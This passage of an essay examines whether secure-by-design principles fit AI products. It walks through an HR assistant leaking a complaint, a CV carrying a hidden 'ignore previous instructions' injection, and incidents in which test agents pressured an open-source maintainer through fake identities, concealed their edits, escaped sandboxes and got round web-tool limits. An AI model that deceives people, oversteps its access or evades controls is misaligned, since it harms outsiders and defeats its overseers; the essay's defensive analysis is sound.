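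This exception could excuse developers from much of the rule. Advice on using a component securely is close to a hardening guide, and many of the same agencies had criticised such guides only a month earlier. When nobody knows how to remove a risk, a warning is far better than silence. But the model's maker decides which risks it cannot remove, and writing a warning takes much less work than spending a year on a remedy. The agencies do not say how anyone else could check that decision.

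The company that builds the assistant should also examine the security of the model's provider before choosing a model, control what data it sends to that provider, and limit what the assistant can do. Lord has taken a stricter position on suppliers. According to 1Password's notes on his March 2026 interview, he argued that a company is responsible for any defect in its product, even one that came from upstream. He was talking about open-source components, but the reasoning applies equally well to a model bought from another company. On this view, the hospital could hold the assistant's maker to account without first proving whose fault the defect was, and the two companies could argue about the cost between themselves.

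### Lord and the permission amplifier

Lord discussed AI in the same interview, nearly a year after he announced his departure from CISA. The host, Dave Lewis, told him about someone who had asked a company's internal assistant, "Who at the company doesn't like me?" The assistant, which ran on a large language model, reportedly searched human resources data and answered. Lord saw this as an example of an AI system letting a user obtain or combine information that the user could not reach alone. Lewis's summary calls such a system a "permission amplifier", which may be Lewis's term rather than Lord's.

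Lewis gives few details of the incident, but a failure of this kind could happen as follows:

1. A company connects an assistant to its email, chat and HR systems so that it can answer questions from staff. The assistant gets its own account, with permission to read all three.
2. An employee who has no right to open colleagues' HR files asks who dislikes him.
3. The assistant looks for relevant records. The HR system checks whether the assistant's account may read the files, finds that it may, and hands over a complaint that a colleague made about the employee.
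4. The assistant writes an answer that names the colleague.

The HR system worked as its administrators had configured it. Access control failed because the system checked the assistant's permissions and nothing checked the employee's. The obvious remedy is to have the assistant act with the permissions of whoever is asking, so that the HR system denies it access to the complaint as it would deny the employee.

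This would not entirely solve the problem, because an assistant can also combine records. The employee might have access to shared calendars, open chat channels and old meeting notes, none of them very revealing. He would never read 10,000 messages to find out who avoids meeting him, but an assistant could do so in moments. Lord pointed out that in many organisations no one person can combine email, chat and HR records into a targeted answer. Lewis (2026), in *Why secure-by-design is an incentives problem, with Bob Lord*, adds that AI systems can do this faster than most access controls were designed to handle.

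Conventional access rules control who may open each record but don't cover conclusions drawn from many records. In the November 2023 guidelines, the agencies partly address this by asking developers to manage an AI system's output according to the sensitivity of the material it draws on. An answer based on a confidential complaint would then be confidential too. The rule would help less with an answer built from 10,000 harmless messages, so a company would also need to limit which sources the assistant may combine and keep records of what it looked up.

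Companies sometimes rely on a written instruction instead, such as telling the assistant never to reveal sensitive HR information. 1Password's notes sum up this approach as "don't be evil". But when someone asks a question, the assistant already has access to the complaint, and the only remaining protection is the model's judgement about whether the instruction applies. The model may not recognise a question about who dislikes the employee as a request for HR information.

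Someone who keeps trying can still get past a model that nearly always judges correctly. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, writes that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If each rewording of the question had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined person learns from each refusal, so the chance could well be higher. Rewording the question can't extract the complaint if the HR system never gives it to the assistant.

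Lewis's story involves no attacker, so on a strict reading it falls outside the October guide, which is about malicious people. But the same weakness would be very useful to an attacker. Someone who stole a junior employee's password would normally get only that employee's access. With such an assistant in place, the thief could also easily search everything the assistant can access.

It is less clear who should have prevented this. In *Chasing Entropy Podcast*, Lewis describes a similar case that he discussed in May 2026 with Jaya Baloo, a co-founder of the security company Aisle. In his summary, the organisation was at fault for not setting boundaries, since the technology had followed its instructions correctly. Dustin Heywood of IBM told him in another episode that AI was exposing existing access problems. The accounts that programs use to log in to other programs had too much access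 long before anyone connected an AI agent to them.

Lord's criticism, as Lewis reports it, is also aimed mainly at companies that give AI systems broad access without mature roles, rights and auditing. He wants protections that match what the system can do. This applies to AI developers only when combined with his general view that manufacturers should not leave customers to make products safe by configuring them.

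In another of Heywood's examples, a user might want an agent to buy concert tickets within a budget and by a certain time. Today's systems rarely have a way to express such a permission, so the agent often gets broad access instead. The customer cannot set these limits unless the manufacturer adds a setting for them.

The table below distinguishes between what CISA, its partners, and Lai and Spring asked for and what one can infer by applying the general guide to AI products.

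| Principle | What the sources ask of an AI developer | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of customer security outcomes | Take responsibility for users further down the supply chain, make the most secure setting the default and provide audit logs free (Australian Cyber Security Centre) | Ship assistants that act with the rights of the person asking, and measure how many customers give them wider access |
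| Radical transparency | Use CVE identifiers (Lai and Spring), list data and models in SBOMs (CISA) and disclose risks that remain (Australian Cyber Security Centre) | Publish how often known attacks still succeed against each version of a model |
| Leading from the top | Make secure by design a top business priority, with senior leaders who understand threats to AI (Australian Cyber Security Centre) | Name an executive who can delay a model's release on security grounds |

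## Do the principles fit AI systems, and have AI developers followed them?

SQL injection is a strong example for the agencies' argument because safe query libraries remove it. Prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text it reads as an instruction and changes what it does, looks similar but has no such remedy. If nobody can design this flaw out, it is unclear what a company must do to make its AI product "secure by design".

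### A flaw without a design fix

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, warns that comparing the two is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A large language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as a single sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next token, with nothing inside the model to separate the instructions from the rest.

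He gives the example of a recruiter's system that prompts a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. Developers can make this attack less likely to succeed, but can't rule it out, by marking the CV as data or by training the model to give priority to their own instructions. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is less effective, since an attacker can reword them.

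David C therefore recommends designing the product on the assumption that someone will fool the model. The damage then depends on what the model can do. If the recruiter's system can only produce a score, the worst result is an undeserved interview. If it can also open other applications and send email, the hidden line could make it email everyone's CVs to a stranger. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A candidate cannot open other people's applications, so the model couldn't either while reading that candidate's CV. Ordinary code outside the model would enforce the limit.

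This rule goes further than the remedy for Lord's example of the workplace assistant, which was to give the assistant only the rights of the employee asking. Here the recruiter asking is allowed to see the applications, and the danger comes from the candidate who wrote the document. The rule solves only part of the problem, because the candidate can still get a better score.

Prompt injection is thus an exception to the agencies' advice to remove whole vulnerability classes, but it still fits their definition of secure by design, which requires reasonable protection and allows for some remaining vulnerabilities. Meeting that definition may still be demanding. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A manufacturer that took responsibility for its customers' security would sometimes have to leave out a feature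 that customers want and competitors already sell. Lord's argument about incentives therefore seems to apply more strongly to prompt injection than to SQL injection, because fixing SQL injection takes some programming time but doesn't remove anything from the product.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, answered CISA's request for comments in February 2024. In its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), the institute called the principles a tractable foundation for traditional software, but said that some security problems unique to AI either fall outside them or require a new reading of them. One is the theft of model weights. A thief can strip out the model's safeguards fairly easily and use it to harm people who never bought anything from its developer. The institute wanted developers to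 take responsibility for "wider societal concerns" as well as for the safety of customers.

The institute also proposed a technical answer, based on work by its president, Max Tegmark, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Software would carry a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, and hardware would not run anything without one. The specification is hard to write. One can state precisely that a program must not send email while it has a stranger's document open, and proving that would strengthen the kind of limit that David C recommends, but nobody has stated as precisely what it means to judge a CV fairly and ignore its author's attempts at persuasion. The institute noted that the field had not yet standardised its specifications and terms.

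In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, Jeremiah Grossman (2026) doubts that any amount of early design would be enough. He points out that the people who built the underlying technologies did not anticipate SQL injection, buffer overflows or hundreds of other attack techniques. Researchers and attackers discovered them later, often after the technology was in wide use. He expects the same of AI, where defenders will guess, often wrongly, and add some of the protection afterwards.

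He is surely right about attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the agencies do not claim otherwise. But his history explains the first SQL injection breaches much better than the recent ones. Attackers were still exploiting the flaw in 2024, two decades after MySQL offered a way to eliminate it, and Lord complains about this long neglect of known remedies. Prompt injection has had a name since 2022, so a company that releases an assistant today can hardly claim to be surprised by it. Grossman and David C nearly agree on what to do next. Grossman would spend the money on the places where an AI system can take action, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems, and would heavily restrict and monitor them.

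Adding protection later may also be less of a problem for AI than for older software. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every customer in an afternoon, whereas the manufacturer in the earlier example had to wait for 10,000 customers to install a patch. The developer can't do this for models that people have downloaded.

AI may make the principles easier to follow for software generally, including the ordinary code around a model. Jack Cable, Lord's former colleague at CISA, has argued that AI coding makes it cheaper to remove whole classes of vulnerability. Much of that work is repetitive. Someone has to find all 40 unsafe queries, replace each one and check that nothing else broke, and companies postpone this because it delays new features. If a coding agent can do most of the work, cost is a weaker excuse for putting it off. OpenSSF's objection that the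 world cannot afford to rewrite its C and C++ code would also be weaker, at least for the most important programs. The saving depends on agents not writing new flaws as fast as they remove old ones. It also doesn't help with prompt injection, because there is no safe version of the code to switch to.

### When the product is the attacker

The guide assumes a malicious outsider, a product, and a customer whom the manufacturer should protect. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a case in which none of the three matched the guide's assumptions.

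According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data inside the network. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Commercial users do not get the models in this form.

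In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 took such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Another agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

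The maintainer refused the code. AISI reported that its investigation had found no real-world harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. The activity had begun on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

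The set-up explains some of this. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside it, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. Yet some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI later replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

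The October 2023 guide offers little to the maintainer, who was not Anthropic's customer in any relevant sense. If anyone was the customer, it was AISI, which suffered no break-in and had chosen the settings itself. Anthropic could have fully met the ownership principle without owing the maintainer anything.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has made the best case that established security practice already covers such incidents. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) discusses an earlier incident at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models running with reduced safeguards in an internal hacking test got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. *EFF to Lawmakers*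 recommends conventional remedies, namely better monitoring and stronger sandboxing, which means sealing the test off from everything else.

By November, McKinney and Python could point to numerous websites that had been breached during tests of frontier models, including the Australian healthcare system's. They argue that basic precautions would probably have prevented the breaches, and that developers discovered most of the breaches long afterwards because they weren't monitoring their own tests closely enough. Security experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) made similar points about AI hacking in general. The governments of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand take a similar position in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, their guide to AI agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, they hold that existing security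 models provide a strong foundation.

AISI's own changes support the EFF's view. The institute now leaves internet access off unless a team justifies it, which applies the secure-by-default principle to a laboratory. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. In a follow-up post, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

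The practices fit the July incident much better than the wording of the principle does, because containment protects strangers and customers equally. The wording still matters because it determines who can complain. It would need to cover anyone the product can reach, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2024. Containment is easier in a test than in ordinary use. An evaluator can cut off the internet, but a customer who buys an agent to book travel or answer email needs it to act on the outside world.

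### Promises and penalties

CISA tried to make the principles more concrete in May 2024 with its Secure by Design Pledge. Companies that signed it promised to work towards measurable progress within a year on seven goals, which included getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication and install patches, reducing at least one class of vulnerability, and publishing accurate CVE records. The 68 companies that signed at the launch included Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, all AI developers, and the total later passed 250.

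The pledge had two weaknesses as a test of AI developers. It covered business software in general, so a company could meet all seven goals without doing anything about prompt injection. Each company also chose how to demonstrate its progress, and CISA could only encourage those that fell short to explain why. The first signers' one-year period ended in May 2025. By then, the initiative's three best-known advisers had left CISA or announced they were leaving.

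The US government's next attempt focused on AI, but it was also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The commitments include internal safety teams and outside auditors. Outside auditors would add a check that the pledge lacked, since its signers assessed their own work.

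The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act turns much of what CISA recommended into law. Manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU must ship them with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must supply security updates. Under the Act's timetable, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning of one. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

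A penalty on that scale changes the calculation that Lord describes, in which delays cost the manufacturer money but breaches harm other people. The voluntary commitments add little to that calculation beyond the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. But the Act covers products and largely excludes services that people use only through a website, which is how many people use chatbots. It also probably would not have helped the open-source maintainer, because the danger did not come from a vulnerability in something the maintainer had bought.

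OpenAI, itself a developer, is now among those who say governments should require companies that build, host or deploy models to secure the systems they control. This is some evidence that voluntary promises are not enough, though a large company may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. OpenAI would place the same duty on users, whereas CISA wanted to reduce the security work users have to do.

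### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 tests the transparency principle for one company. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said that the impact was minimal and that it had notified each agency.

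Few software companies publish this sort of thing, and the guide did not clearly ask for it, since the agencies had in mind attacks on a manufacturer's own systems. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many of the details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. The common worry that disclosure helps attackers is more convincing here than when a manufacturer raises it about its own products, because the flaws were in other organisations' systems and those organisations may not have fixed them yet.

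A public report helps other developers learn, which is what the agencies wanted from transparency, but the owner of an affected website needs to hear quickly what the model did there.

A developer can only pass on what it has noticed, and Anthropic had already shown that serious incidents can be hard to notice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic had published a month earlier, described four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It missed a batch of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else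 as serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that its own search had failed, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. The failure also supports McKinney and Python's complaint about monitoring. Anthropic did not know about the break-in for seven months, so during that time it could not have told the owner of the affected system.
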